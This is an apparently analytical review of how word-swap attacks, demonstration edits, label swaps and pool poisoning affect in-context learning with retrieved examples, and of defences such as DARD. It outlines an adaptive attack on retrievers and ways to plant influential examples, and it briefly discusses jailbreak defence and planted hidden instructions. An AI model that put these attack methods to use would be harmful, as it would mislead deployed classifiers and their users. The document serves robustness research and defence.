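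The instructions in *adv-retreival-icl* (2024), the code repository of Yu and colleagues, also leave the question open because they don't specify when the retriever runs. They list separate attack scripts for random selection, kNN-ICL and retrieval, and install a modified copy of TextAttack, the software library that supplies the attacks.

The answer matters because a deployed system never receives the original input $x$. If someone submits "a muted plot and stiff acting", the system has to retrieve demonstrations for those words. If Yu and colleagues retrieved again for each version, their results describe such a system directly. If they retrieved only once, the demonstrations were chosen partly using words the attacker had removed, which a deployed system could not do. Random selection ignores the input, so its results are the same either way, and only retrieval's advantage of 4 to 5 points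 is uncertain.

Retrieving examples only once wouldn't necessarily make the defence look stronger than it is, though. The attack would have searched for words that fool the model with one set of demonstrations, and those words may not work with another. To be sure of success, an attacker would have to run the search against the live system, including its retriever.

Some systems could retrieve the same examples despite an attack by searching with text the attacker doesn't control. A shop could choose examples by product description instead of by the customer's comment. The choice of examples would be harder to manipulate, but the examples would help the model less in judging whether the comment is positive.

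### How one changed word affects BM25

BM25 matches exact words, so changing a word in the input loses that word's matches in the pool. The next table repeats the first section's scoring of "a dull plot and wooden acting" against three pool sentences, this time using altered versions of the review. The two highest scores are in bold.

| Version of the review | "a dull plot with stale jokes" (negative) | "superb acting lifts a thin plot" (positive) | "charming wooden puppets in a warm, funny film" (positive) |
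|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **1.64** | **1.50** | 1.02 |
| "dull" becomes "muted" | 0.44 | **1.50** | **1.02** |
| "dull" becomes "dlul" | 0.44 | **1.50** | **1.02** |
| "dull" becomes "stale" | **1.64** | **1.50** | 1.02 |
| "muted plot and stiff acting" | **0.44** | **1.50** | 0 |

With two demonstrations, the original review gets one negative example and one positive. Changing "dull" to "muted" removes the negative example, so the prompt now has two positive demonstrations followed by a milder review, and both changes help the attack. The typo "dlul" has the same effect on retrieval as "muted", because neither word occurs in the pool. Changing "dull" to "stale" does not harm retrieval, because "stale" happens to occur in the same sentence as "dull".

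Changing "wooden" to "stiff" as well removes the match with the puppets and brings the negative example back, so a later step of an attack can undo the damage an earlier step did to retrieval.

A pool of thousands would contain many other negative reviews with "wooden" or "acting", so losing one match would usually matter less. But attacks target the most influential words, which in a review are usually those that express an opinion. Once "dull" and "wooden" are gone, "plot" and "acting" remain, and both occur in good and bad reviews. The retriever may still find reviews on the same subject, but their labels will be a poorer guide. TREC questions may be less affected if the attack leaves the words that identify their type, such as "who" or "where".

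Yu and colleagues split the text into the word pieces that BERT uses before applying BM25. This keeps common words whole but breaks rarer ones into two or more fragments, which BM25 counts as if they were words.

Splitting words into pieces can preserve part of a match. In the BERT-Attack example on RTE, "leaching" became "leachmanufacturing". A whole-word search would find no match between them, but if both begin with the piece "leach", the altered word still matches pool examples about leaching. Splitting helps less with a short, common word such as "dull", which is probably a single piece. A typo would break it into fragments that have little to do with the original and could even match fragments of unrelated words. Splitting doesn't help with synonyms, because words like "muted" and "dull" share no useful pieces.

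### How one changed word affects an embedding

An embedding retriever can still find similar examples after a good synonym swap, because "a muted plot" and "a dull plot" should have similar vectors. Attacks such as TextFooler make this easier by rejecting changes that move the sentence embedding too far. Typos can be harder to handle because embedding models, like language models, split words into pieces. A typo can produce unfamiliar pieces that move the vector, even when a human reader would hardly notice the mistake.

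A limit on how far the vector moves doesn't guarantee that the nearest examples stay the same. TextBugger accepts an altered text if its cosine with the original is at least 0.8. Suppose the retriever used the same embeddings, and a pool example also had a cosine of 0.8 with the original. Each cosine corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The altered text could have moved straight towards the example or straight away from it, so their new cosine could be anything from

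$$0.8 \times 0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.28 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 1$$

(0.6 is the sine of the same angle.) Such extremes are unlikely to happen by chance, because a vector with hundreds of numbers can move in many directions. An attacker who searches for changes that affect retrieval could get closer to these extremes.

### Tests of retrievers on altered queries

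Earlier work on typos focused on BERT-based retrievers. Zhuang and Zuccon found that misspelled queries made these retrievers less accurate, and Penha and colleagues found sizeable losses in accuracy even when a reworded query kept its meaning.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, repeated such tests on eight embedding models, most built from large language models. They altered queries from four document-search datasets in five ways, such as misspelling one word or replacing one with a synonym. They measured the percentage fall in nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

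The retrievers differed most clearly on MS MARCO, a set of short web searches. One misspelling lowered the score of Contriever, a BERT-style retriever, by about 42%, and that of BGE-M3 by about 17%. Among retrievers built from large language models, three general-purpose ones lost only 6% to 12%, but two specialised for reasoning lost about 27%, so a newer retriever isn't always better at handling typos.

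The newer retrievers handled synonyms less well than typos. One synonym replacement lowered the scores on MS MARCO by 22% to 27% across the models, and the newer ones had much less of an advantage than they had with typos. Some of the loss may come from poor synonyms. In one query about when a phone came out, "did come out" became "did arriving out".

Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, found much smaller losses for most retrievers. They tested four models on BRIGHT, a set of long questions that require reasoning, and replaced one to three words in each question with synonyms.

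| Retriever | Original score | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.3 | 24.5 |
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 18.7 |

BGE, a smaller model, kept about 98% to 99% of its score under every kind of change tested. ReasonIR, a model specialised for reasoning, fell to 19.8 when Abdallah and colleagues inserted one or two unrelated words.

Both studies tested GTE-Qwen2. Its score fell by more than a fifth on MS MARCO but rose slightly on BRIGHT. The most likely reason is query length. MS MARCO's web searches average six words, while the average in BRIGHT's tasks ranges from about 90 to more than 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a few replacements change only a small part of a BRIGHT query. Li and colleagues also suggest that longer queries are less sensitive to rewording. Most film reviews and TREC questions are closer in length to MS MARCO queries, so the larger losses are more relevant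 to them.

We can't use these percentages to calculate how much protection a classifier would lose. A typical MS MARCO query has about one relevant passage among 8.8 million, and missing it counts as a failure. A film review may have hundreds of useful neighbours, and if one drops out, another with the same label may replace it. But both studies altered words without trying to fool a classifier, whereas an attacker chooses words deliberately and usually changes more than one.

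Neither study altered the queries for BM25, SBERT or Instructor, the three retrievers in the main test. Contriever is probably the most similar to SBERT of the models tested, and it did worst on typos. A developer worried about typos could use a larger embedding model, though retrieval would be slower. Abdallah and colleagues measured an average of 12 milliseconds per query for a version of SBERT and 209 for GTE-Qwen2.

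### What an adaptive attack would change

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Nothing in the design of TextBugger, TextFooler or BERT-Attack takes account of a retriever. An attack on retrieval would differ in several ways:

1. It would test each altered text on the complete system, including a new search for demonstrations, and keep the change that does most damage overall.
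2. It would rank words by their combined effect. Deleting "dull" might barely change the model's reading of the review but remove every negative example from the prompt.
3. It would propose replacements with the pool in mind. Against BM25, it could prefer synonyms that are rare in general but occur in examples with the wrong label. Against an embedding retriever, it could prefer changes that move the text's vector towards such examples.
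4. It would search more widely, because a change that looks useless alone may alter the demonstrations when combined with another.

The first two steps require no more access than TextFooler already needs, since the attacker can still use the system's confidence scores. If Yu and colleagues retrieved examples again for every altered version of the input, their attacks included the first two steps without being redesigned. The third step requires some knowledge of the pool, which is easy to get when a developer uses a public dataset.

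An attacker could also run a far larger search than TextFooler, which averaged 166 queries to the model on short reviews. The word-swapping attacks in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* could test up to about 131,000 altered texts. That paper attacked the texts being ranked instead of the query, but the same kind of search would work on a review.

The ASR of 54% to 55% comes from testing retrieval against three particular attacks, none of them adaptive, so a better-informed attacker might exceed it. A larger search would also weaken random selection, so retrieval might still do better of the two, but retrieval gives the attacker a target that random selection doesn't.

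Yu and colleagues suggest that future work should look for certified robustness, a proof that no allowed change to the input can alter the model's answer. With retrieval, the proof would have to cover every set of demonstrations that the retriever could select for an altered input. A simpler first step would be to run the existing attacks twice, once keeping the original demonstrations and once retrieving again after every change, and report how many demonstrations changed and whether their labels changed too.

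## What happens when the demonstrations themselves are altered?

Retrieval usually makes a model easier to fool when an attacker edits the wording of the demonstrations. In tests by Yu and colleagues, such edits removed 24% of the model's accuracy with random demonstrations and 28% to 31% with retrieved ones. Swapping the labels removed about 90% with both random and retrieved demonstrations. Studies of pools containing mislabelled examples suggest that these do more harm when their text resembles the test input. The larger practical risk is probably that someone who can add examples to the pool can use retrieval to choose which inputs those examples affect.

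### Editing the text, the labels or the pool

AdvICL edits the text of the demonstrations without changing their labels or the test input. Wang, Liu and colleagues adapted it from TextBugger in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). AdvICL ranks words and tries typos and similar words in much the same way as TextBugger, but applies the similarity limit of 0.8 to each demonstration separately instead of to the whole prompt.

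In one example, LLaMA-7B had to classify the subject of an encyclopedia article about a footballer, and it answered "Athlete" with 89% confidence. After the AdvICL attack put a few typos into the four demonstrations, such as "Rievr" for "River" in an article about a Romanian river, the model changed its answer to "Artist".

With eight random demonstrations, AdvICL's success rate against that model was 56% on SST-2, 91% on TREC and 100% on RTE. With one demonstration, the rates fell to 42%, 42% and 78%, probably because a shorter prompt gives the attack fewer words to change.

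Yu and colleagues used a more restricted version of the attack on LLaMA-2-7B. They capped the changes at 15%, and on RTE and MNLI they let the attack edit only the short statement in each demonstration, not the passage. With random demonstrations, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on SST-2, 19% on TREC and 14% on RTE. The models differ too, but the restrictions probably explain much of the gap. An attacker without them could therefore do more damage than the results below suggest.

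An edit to a demonstration can cause a wrong answer even when the demonstration's label is still correct. One RTE prompt contained the statement "slovenia has 5.5 million inhabitants", labelled false. The attack changed "million" to "billion". The statement was still false, but the model then gave the wrong answer to a question about a dispute over territorial waters.

Yu and colleagues devised Swap-Labels, an attack that changes only the demonstrations' labels. It replaces each label in turn with a meaningless word to see which ones matter most, then swaps the most important ones for wrong labels until the model's answer changes. In one example, the model had to judge whether a statement that the proceeds of an auction went to Katharine Hepburn's family was true. Changing two of the four labels from true to false, including the label on a demonstration with the same statement, changed the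 model's answer to false as well.

A stricter version, Swap-Labels (Fix), keeps the number of each label unchanged, so if it turns one "true" into "false", it must turn a "false" into "true" elsewhere. This stops the attack from filling the prompt with the wrong label and exploiting the model's bias towards the most common label.

In the last attack, Yu and colleagues contaminated the pool by replacing half of its examples with sentences from news articles unrelated to the task.

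### Results with eight demonstrations

These are the attack success rates (ASR) in percent, averaged over the six datasets:

| Selection method | AdvICL | Swap-Labels | Swap-Labels (Fix) | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.13 | 88.78 | 59.84 | 4.00 |
| BM25 | 27.68 | 90.59 | 53.02 | 4.82 |
| SBERT | 31.49 | 91.22 | 54.55 | 6.37 |
| Instructor | 31.25 | 88.87 | 56.42 | 5.23 |
| kNN-ICL | 77.20 | 65.20 | 61.40 | 6.11 |

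In their abstract, Yu and colleagues summarise this as a 2% increase in ASR for demonstration attacks, but the body of the paper gives a range of 1% to 6%. It isn't clear how they calculated either figure. Averaged over AdvICL and the two label swaps, the ASR is 1.5 points higher with SBERT than with random selection, 1.3 points higher with Instructor and half a point lower with BM25. These averages combine opposite effects, since retrieval raised AdvICL's success rate by 4 to 7 points and lowered that of Swap-Labels (Fix) by 3 to 7 points.

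kNN-ICL, which lets similar stored examples vote on the answer, did far worse than the other methods against AdvICL. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small edit to a demonstration can greatly change which stored examples count as neighbours. Some of the kNN-ICL data is doubtful, however. Its accuracy on SST-2 after Swap-Labels is 30.11%, with a spread of 4.47, at all four prompt lengths.

### Edited text

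The next table shows AdvICL's success rate on each dataset, calculated from the accuracies in the appendix.

| Dataset | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.6 | 15.6 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| RTE | 14.3 | 18.8 | 27.5 | 28.1 |
| MR | 22.9 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| CR | 22.8 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| MNLI | 32.5 | 38.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| TREC | 18.7 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 31.3 |

(The main results list 25.63% for BM25 on SST-2, which looks like a misprint for 15.63%. With the lower figure, BM25's average would be 26.7%.)

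Every retriever did worse than random selection on five of the six datasets and better on SST-2. The evidence is strongest on RTE and CR, where each retriever's accuracy after the attack was below that of random selection by at least two and a half times the spread between random draws. On MR, MNLI and TREC, a different random draw could have closed the gap.

The attack success rate (ASR) also overstates the loss from retrieval, because retrieval starts from higher clean accuracy. After the AdvICL attack, the model's average accuracy was 60.7% with random demonstrations, 60.2% with BM25, 57.2% with SBERT and 57.1% with Instructor. Compared with random demonstrations, SBERT gives 3.5 fewer correct answers per 100 when the demonstrations have been attacked and 3.3 more when they haven't. It would therefore give more correct answers overall unless about half or more of all prompts were attacked.

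Retrieval helped against altered test inputs only in longer prompts, but it did worse against AdvICL, which alters the demonstrations, at every prompt length. The retrieved row below averages the three retrievers.

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, random | 17.7 | 21.6 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| ASR, retrieved | 24.3 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 32.9 |

With two demonstrations, most of the gap comes from MNLI. The appendix probably contains a copying error, because it lists the same accuracy for random selection on RTE and TREC, both with two demonstrations (60.73%) and with sixteen (59.21%). The figures for eight demonstrations don't have this problem.

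### Swapped labels

Unrestricted label swaps succeed so often that the selection method can make little difference. The rates for retrieval are even higher without TREC. On the other five datasets, the attack succeeded on average 93% of the time with random selection and 98% to 99% of the time with retrieval.

These rates don't contradict the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels lower a model's performance by only 0 to 5 points. Some random labels are correct, and the wrong ones don't all push the model towards the same answer, whereas Swap-Labels picks the labels that will do the most damage on one particular input.

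It is also debatable whether the model is wrong to follow altered labels, since the demonstrations are there to define the task. Yu and colleagues gave altered RTE prompts to students, whose accuracy fell from 88% to 81% after AdvICL, 75% after Swap-Labels (Fix) and 63% after Swap-Labels. Irrelevant text had no effect. The students were more robust than the model, but labels that contradict their text confuse people too.

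Models differ in how readily they follow labels that contradict what they learned in training. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that in-context learning without fine-tuning performed very poorly on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" reversed. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested could learn reversed labels from demonstrations. A model that ignores reversed labels should be harder to attack by swapping the labels in its demonstrations, but it is also harder to teach a new task.

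When the attack has to keep the balance of labels, retrieval seems to help:

| Dataset | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 66.8 | 69.3 |
| RTE | 58.3 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| MR | 75.4 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 65.3 |
| CR | 77.9 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| MNLI | 43.8 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| TREC | 40.6 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| **Average** | **59.8** | **53.0** | **54.5** | **56.4** |

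(The main results give 91.87% for random selection on CR, but the appendix implies 77.9%, and only that figure fits the published average.)

Most of this advantage comes from TREC. Without it, the average would be 63.7% for random selection, 61.7% for BM25, 63.5% for SBERT and 67.0% for Instructor. Retrieval also did better on MR and CR, but the difference may be luck, because the accuracy of random selection varied by 15 to 17 points between draws. On MNLI, retrieval was about 20 to 26 points worse, and random selection hardly varied between draws.

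The TREC result may partly reflect the attack's balance rule. If a retriever returns eight questions with the same label, there is nothing to swap. With seven of one label and one of another, there are only eight possible arrangements, compared with 70 for four of each. Randomly chosen TREC questions have a mixture of six labels, which allows thousands of arrangements. Yu and colleagues don't report how mixed the retrieved labels were. Retrieval also did better on TREC against unrestricted swaps, at 45% to 56% compared with 66%, so the balance rule can't be the whole explanation.

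### Irrelevant text

Replacing half the pool with news sentences reduced the model's accuracy by only 4% to 6%. With random selection, about four of the eight demonstrations would be irrelevant, so irrelevant examples evidently do little harm. A retriever should select few of the news sentences because they don't resemble the test input. Retrieval still did slightly worse than random selection, perhaps because the replacement removed half of the closest matches.

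### Does the model rely too much on similar examples?

Yu and colleagues attribute the AdvICL result to the model relying too heavily on retrieved demonstrations. Earlier evidence on label copying makes this plausible, and the MNLI results with swapped labels fit it. The TREC results do not fit it. The model should rely heavily on near-identical questions, so retrieval should have made label swaps more successful, but it made them less successful.

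If a model gives too much weight to similar examples, wrong labels should harm it more when the examples are retrieved than when they are drawn at random. AdvICL isn't the best test of this explanation because it leaves the labels correct, but studies of pools with mistaken labels can test it without an attacker.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks that call for a written answer, such as answering questions or writing computer commands. They replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in the pool with wrong ones, which were either irrelevant answers taken from a different task or related but false answers written by ChatGPT. In one case, a demonstration gave "tissues" as the smallest unit of an organ, and the model repeated "tissues" when asked a similar question about living things.

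The entries below are scores averaged over the six tasks. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the right one. "Similar" means the examples were selected by embedding similarity, and the last column adds a filter that Gao and colleagues designed.

| Wrong answers in the pool | Random | Similar | Similar, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
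| 20% irrelevant | 30.6 | 33.8 | 40.1 |
| 40% irrelevant | 22.4 | 25.1 | 34.7 |
| 60% irrelevant | 14.4 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 20% related | 33.7 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| 40% related | 31.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| 60% related | 27.3 | 30.1 | 34.2 |

Similar examples kept a higher average score than random ones at every noise rate, but their lead shrank from 6.7 points to 1.0 with irrelevant answers and to 2.8 with related ones. On GeoQuery, where the model translates questions about geography into database queries, similar examples went from 16 points ahead to 4 points behind. This is consistent with over-reliance, although part of the lead would have shrunk anyway as both methods lost accuracy.

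Gao and colleagues found a sharper contrast when testing an older model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, on film reviews and news topics. Wrong labels barely affected accuracy with random demonstrations but lowered it significantly with similar ones. This is the most direct support for Yu and colleagues' explanation, and it concerns the same kind of task.

In *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) flipped 20% of the labels in four classification datasets and found almost no difference between random and retrieved demonstrations. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 74.3% with random demonstrations, 74.3% with BM25 and 74.1% with embedding similarity. Without results for the original labels, we can't tell whether retrieval lost an advantage or never had one on these tasks.

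Low rates of mislabelling may not matter much in classification. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave Llama-2-7B ten demonstrations similar to each input, drawn from a pool. When 20% of the pool was mislabelled, the model lost about 1 point of accuracy on paraphrase detection, 1 on film reviews and 4 on hate speech. At 50%, it lost 10, 9 and 16. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which performance holds up below 40% noise and then falls quickly.

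All of these studies chose the errors at random, but real mistakes may cluster. Annotators who misunderstand sarcasm, for example, will mislabel only the sarcastic reviews. Suppose that 20% of a pool's labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered, about 1% of prompts with eight demonstrations will contain five or more wrong labels. If instead 60% of sarcastic reviews are mislabelled, a retriever that gives each sarcastic review eight other sarcastic ones will supply five or more wrong labels 59% of the time. Random selection would keep the rate at about 1% because it would spread the mistakes across all prompts.

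### Filtering out mistaken labels

The filter from Gao and colleagues uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})\right)$$

A wrong answer tends to raise an example's perplexity, but so does a difficult question, so a single cut-off for the whole pool would not separate the two. The filter therefore compares each example's perplexity with that of its neighbours, which should be about equally difficult.

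1. For each demonstration that the retriever selects, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
2. Rank the five examples by perplexity, each with its answer attached.
3. If the selected demonstration is in the more surprising half, replace it with its nearest neighbour from the less surprising half.

When 40% of the answers were irrelevant, this method raised the average score for similar examples from 25.1 to 34.7. On a clean pool, it lowered the score by half a point. The method depends on most of the neighbours being right, so it helped less as errors became more common. On four of the tasks, the gain fell from about 10 points with 60% irrelevant answers to less than 1 point with 90%. Clustered mistakes would also make the method less effective, even in a mostly correct pool, because most of the neighbours within a cluster would be wrong.

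Kang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a small set of trusted labels, covering 10% of the data, to read ten demonstrations at once and correct their labels. This raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy, averaged over noise rates from 0 to 50%, from 72.0% to 77.2% on paraphrases, from 47.2% to 49.5% on film reviews and from 63.7% to 70.2% on hate speech.

Askari and colleagues found that giving doubtful examples less weight worked better than removing them. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model's predictions on other data. Combining this estimate with similarity raised average accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Deleting the 10% of examples that looked most harmful lowered accuracy slightly and worked no better than deleting 10% at random.

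### Deliberately poisoned pools

An attacker can place errors where they do the most harm. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, studied an attacker who can alter the wording of examples in the pool but knows neither the test inputs nor the target model. The attacker changes up to five words or characters per example, or adds up to five tokens at the end, and leaves the labels correct. The attacker uses a freely available model to search for the changes that most disturb that model's internal representation of the prompt.

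When the attack had altered the whole SST-2 pool, Llama-2-7B's accuracy with five random demonstrations fell from 88.6% to 18.5% with changed words. GPT-4 fell from 95.1% to 81.5%, even though the attack had used Llama-2-7B to choose the words. (He and colleagues published the paper at a conference in 2025, but both models date from 2023.)

An accuracy of 18.5% is far below chance on a task with two labels. The attack doesn't target any particular wrong answer, so the model may often have written something that was neither "positive" nor "negative", which would count as an error. Yu and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the valid labels, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

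An attacker would rarely control the whole pool of demonstrations. With 10% of them poisoned, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 fell by more than 7%, and with 20% it fell by 15%. With 10% poisoned, 41% of prompts with five random demonstrations contain at least one poisoned demonstration.

He and colleagues tested only random selection, which dilutes a small attack. If someone adds one bad example to CR's pool of 3,394 and the system draws eight new demonstrations for each input, the example will appear in about one prompt in 420. With retrieval, an example worded like reviews of one product will appear mainly in prompts about that product. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider can make text planted in a document collection very likely to be retrieved, even without seeing the rest of the collection. The planted text contained hidden instructions,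 not labelled examples, but embedding retrievers select both in the same way.

Retrieval can also limit the damage. If a developer uses the same demonstrations for every input, a single successful change can affect every input. Wang and colleagues tested this by tuning the edits on 15 inputs and then trying the edited demonstrations on new ones. With eight demonstrations, the edited versions destroyed 72% of LLaMA-7B's accuracy on encyclopedia articles, 50% on TREC and 41% on SST-2, but only 10% on RTE. With retrieval, a bad example affects only the inputs that resemble it. That is enough for an attacker who wants to protect one product from criticism, but disabling the whole system would require planting many examples.

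### Who can write to a pool?

AdvICL and Swap-Labels assume that the attacker can see the finished prompt for a particular input and change it. Few outsiders could do that. Adding examples to the pool is often much easier, depending on where the examples come from:

| Source of the examples | Who could plant one | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| A public dataset | Its publisher or host | Text and label |
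| Paid annotators | An annotator | Usually only the label |
| Reviews with star ratings | Any customer | Text and label |
| Corrections from users, such as "not spam" | Any user | Label, and often the text |
| Inputs that the model has already labelled | Anyone who can submit one | Text, and the label if they fool the model |

In the last case, an attack on a test input can become an attack on the demonstrations. If the model mislabels a reworded complaint as a positive review, the complaint enters the pool with that label, and the retriever may then select it for similar complaints.

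Wang and colleagues call for safeguards on how developers store, retrieve and verify demonstrations. Developers could detect later edits by comparing each approved example with a protected copy, but this wouldn't help if the example was already bad when it was approved. For new examples, they could compare each label with those of similar examples from other contributors, and with the model's own answer when it sees no demonstrations. A person could then review the disagreements. Limiting each contributor to one example per prompt would make it harder to plant a cluster of bad examples, though an attacker could open several accounts.

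Reading examples for signs of tampering is less reliable. Annotators rated 88% to 96% of the demonstration sets edited by AdvICL as coherent, grammatical and fluent. Perplexity doesn't cleanly separate poisoned text from the original either. He et al. measured an average log perplexity of 5.5 for original SST-2 examples and 6.7 after synonym changes, and the ranges overlap.

Paraphrasing the whole pool with another language model works better against added tokens than against synonym swaps. After GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned examples, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy over five datasets rose from 15% to 65% where the attack had added tokens at the end, but only from about 16% to 40% where it had replaced words with synonyms. Paraphrasing drops meaningless additions but need not undo a plausible synonym. It also leaves labels unchanged, so it offers no protection against an ordinary review with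 the wrong rating.

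## Do altered or more varied demonstrations defend better than similar ones?

Adding altered examples to the pool greatly improved robustness in the only direct test, which Yu and colleagues ran on RTE. With SBERT as the retriever, accuracy under attack rose from 9% to 31%, about the same as with adversarial training. But the altered examples came from the same three attacks that the team used to test the defence. In two studies that put altered examples into prompts without retrieval, the benefit was only a point or two. Varied examples look more promising than altered ones on harder tasks, especially when a method also selects for similarity, but nobody has tested selecting for both variety and similarity under attack.

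### How DARD works

Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences (DARD) is a five-step method that takes its main idea from adversarial training. It adds attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the demonstration pool instead of using them to change the model's weights.

1. Run the retriever on every test input, collect the eight training examples that it selects each time, and remove duplicates.
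2. Attack each collected example with TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, as if it were a test input. The prompt for this contains one demonstration.
3. Keep the altered versions that fool the model, and give each one the label of the original.
4. Add them to the pool, next to the originals.
5. Retrieve eight demonstrations for each new input as usual, but never take more than one from the same family, meaning an original and its altered versions.

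The last step matters because the versions of an example are nearly identical. Yu and colleagues found that, without the limit, most of the retrieved demonstrations were versions of the same few examples, which lowered both accuracy and robustness.

The small pool of film-review sentences shows how this could help. Changing "dull" to "muted" in the test review left BM25 with two positive demonstrations, because it lost the match with "a dull plot with stale jokes". Suppose DARD had already attacked that example and added "a muted plot with stale jokes", labelled negative. These are the new BM25 scores for "a muted plot and wooden acting":

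| Pool sentence | Label | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| a muted plot with stale jokes (added) | negative | 1.79 |
| superb acting lifts a thin plot | positive | 1.64 |
| charming wooden puppets in a warm, funny film | positive | 1.25 |
| a dull plot with stale jokes | negative | 0.31 |

The prompt again has a negative example, which also shows the model that a "muted" plot can be a complaint. But BM25 finds the added sentence only because both attacks used the same synonym. If the attacker had written "a subdued plot", neither negative sentence would have ranked in the top two. An embedding retriever should depend less on the exact word.

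If Yu and colleagues retrieved examples only once, using the original text, the closest matches would usually have been unaltered examples, and DARD would have changed few prompts. SBERT's large gain suggests that altered examples did appear in the prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

### Results on RTE

The next table compares each retriever with and without DARD. The ASR and attacked accuracy are averages over the three attacks, and all figures are percentages.

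| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 73.04 | 85.34 | 10.7 |
| BM25 | 71.48 | 74.08 | 18.5 |
| BM25 with DARD | 74.39 | 63.01 | 27.5 |
| SBERT | 72.20 | 88.21 | 8.5 |
| SBERT with DARD | 72.16 or 74.16 | 58.53 | 30.7 |
| Instructor | 73.29 | 82.47 | 12.8 |
| Instructor with DARD | 71.26 or 71.38 | 71.70 | 20.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.22 | 60.47 | 30.5 |

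Yu and colleagues report a 15% reduction in ASR, the difference between SBERT with DARD (58.53%) and BM25 without it (74.08%). That comparison changes the retriever as well as the pool. With the retriever held constant, DARD lowered the ASR by 11 points with BM25, 30 with SBERT and 11 with Instructor. The 15% figure therefore understates DARD's effect with SBERT and overstates it with the other two.

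On RTE, SBERT went from the worst of the three retrievers to the best. Its attacked accuracy rose by 22 points, compared with 9 for BM25 and 7 for Instructor. Instructor also uses embeddings, so their ability to match altered texts that share no words does not by itself explain SBERT's larger gain. The paper offers no explanation, and with one dataset it is hard to rule out that the result is peculiar to that run.

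The paper also states that DARD with SBERT outperforms adversarial training, by 2 points of ASR. But their accuracy under attack is practically equal, since DARD leads by only 0.15 points, less than half a question in a test set of 277. Adversarial training has the higher ASR mainly because its clean accuracy is higher, which gave the attacks more correct answers to overturn. It kept more correct answers than DARD after TextFooler (44.8% against 41.2%) and fewer after TextBugger and BERT-Attack. For a developer who can do either, adversarial training looks better, since it is practically as accurate under attack and 3 to 5 points more accurate on clean text.

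The adversarially trained model also had random demonstrations in its prompt. Retrieved demonstrations, with or without DARD, might have improved it further, but the team didn't test this.

None of these defences makes the model safe against an attacker. The best method was right on only 31% of attacked questions. About half of RTE's statements are true, so a program that always answered "true" would be right about half the time, however the text was changed.

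### Weaknesses in the test

The most serious problem is that the same three attacks, TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, were used both to produce the altered examples and to test the defence. TextFooler's source of synonyms is fixed, so it will often propose the same replacements for a word in the pool and in the test input, but a different attack might not. Researchers could check this with the existing code by building the pool with two of the attacks and testing it with the third, leaving out each attack in turn. An adaptive attack could also search for wording unlike any of the added examples.

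Evidence from a different kind of attack, jailbreaks, suggests that examples defend better when they match the attack. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added examples of harmful requests with safe replies to the prompts of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A jailbreak called Skeleton Key succeeded 53% of the time with no defence, 41% with a fixed set of ordinary examples and 43% with examples of another jailbreak. When the prompts included four examples of the jailbreak being used, the average success rate fell below 10%.

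The retriever must then find the right examples. For Skeleton Key and one other jailbreak, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for the retriever to find them almost every time, even among 50,000 others. Word-swap attacks are probably harder to match this way, because two reviews attacked by TextFooler may share only a few odd synonyms, while jailbreaks often wrap a request in a long, recognisable template.

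DARD also uses the test inputs to choose which examples to attack, and a deployed system would not have those inputs in advance. This makes little difference for a pool as small as RTE's, because a developer could attack all 2,489 examples. Attacking all 67,348 examples in SST-2's pool would take much more work.

Keeping only the alterations that fool the model is also risky, because some of them fool it by changing the right answer and then enter the pool with the wrong label. The attacks only slightly lowered students' accuracy on RTE, but the right answer could have changed more often in successful attacks, since those are the ones where the model changed its answer too. Retrieved examples with wrong labels can do more harm than random ones, so it would be worth having a person check a sample of the additions.

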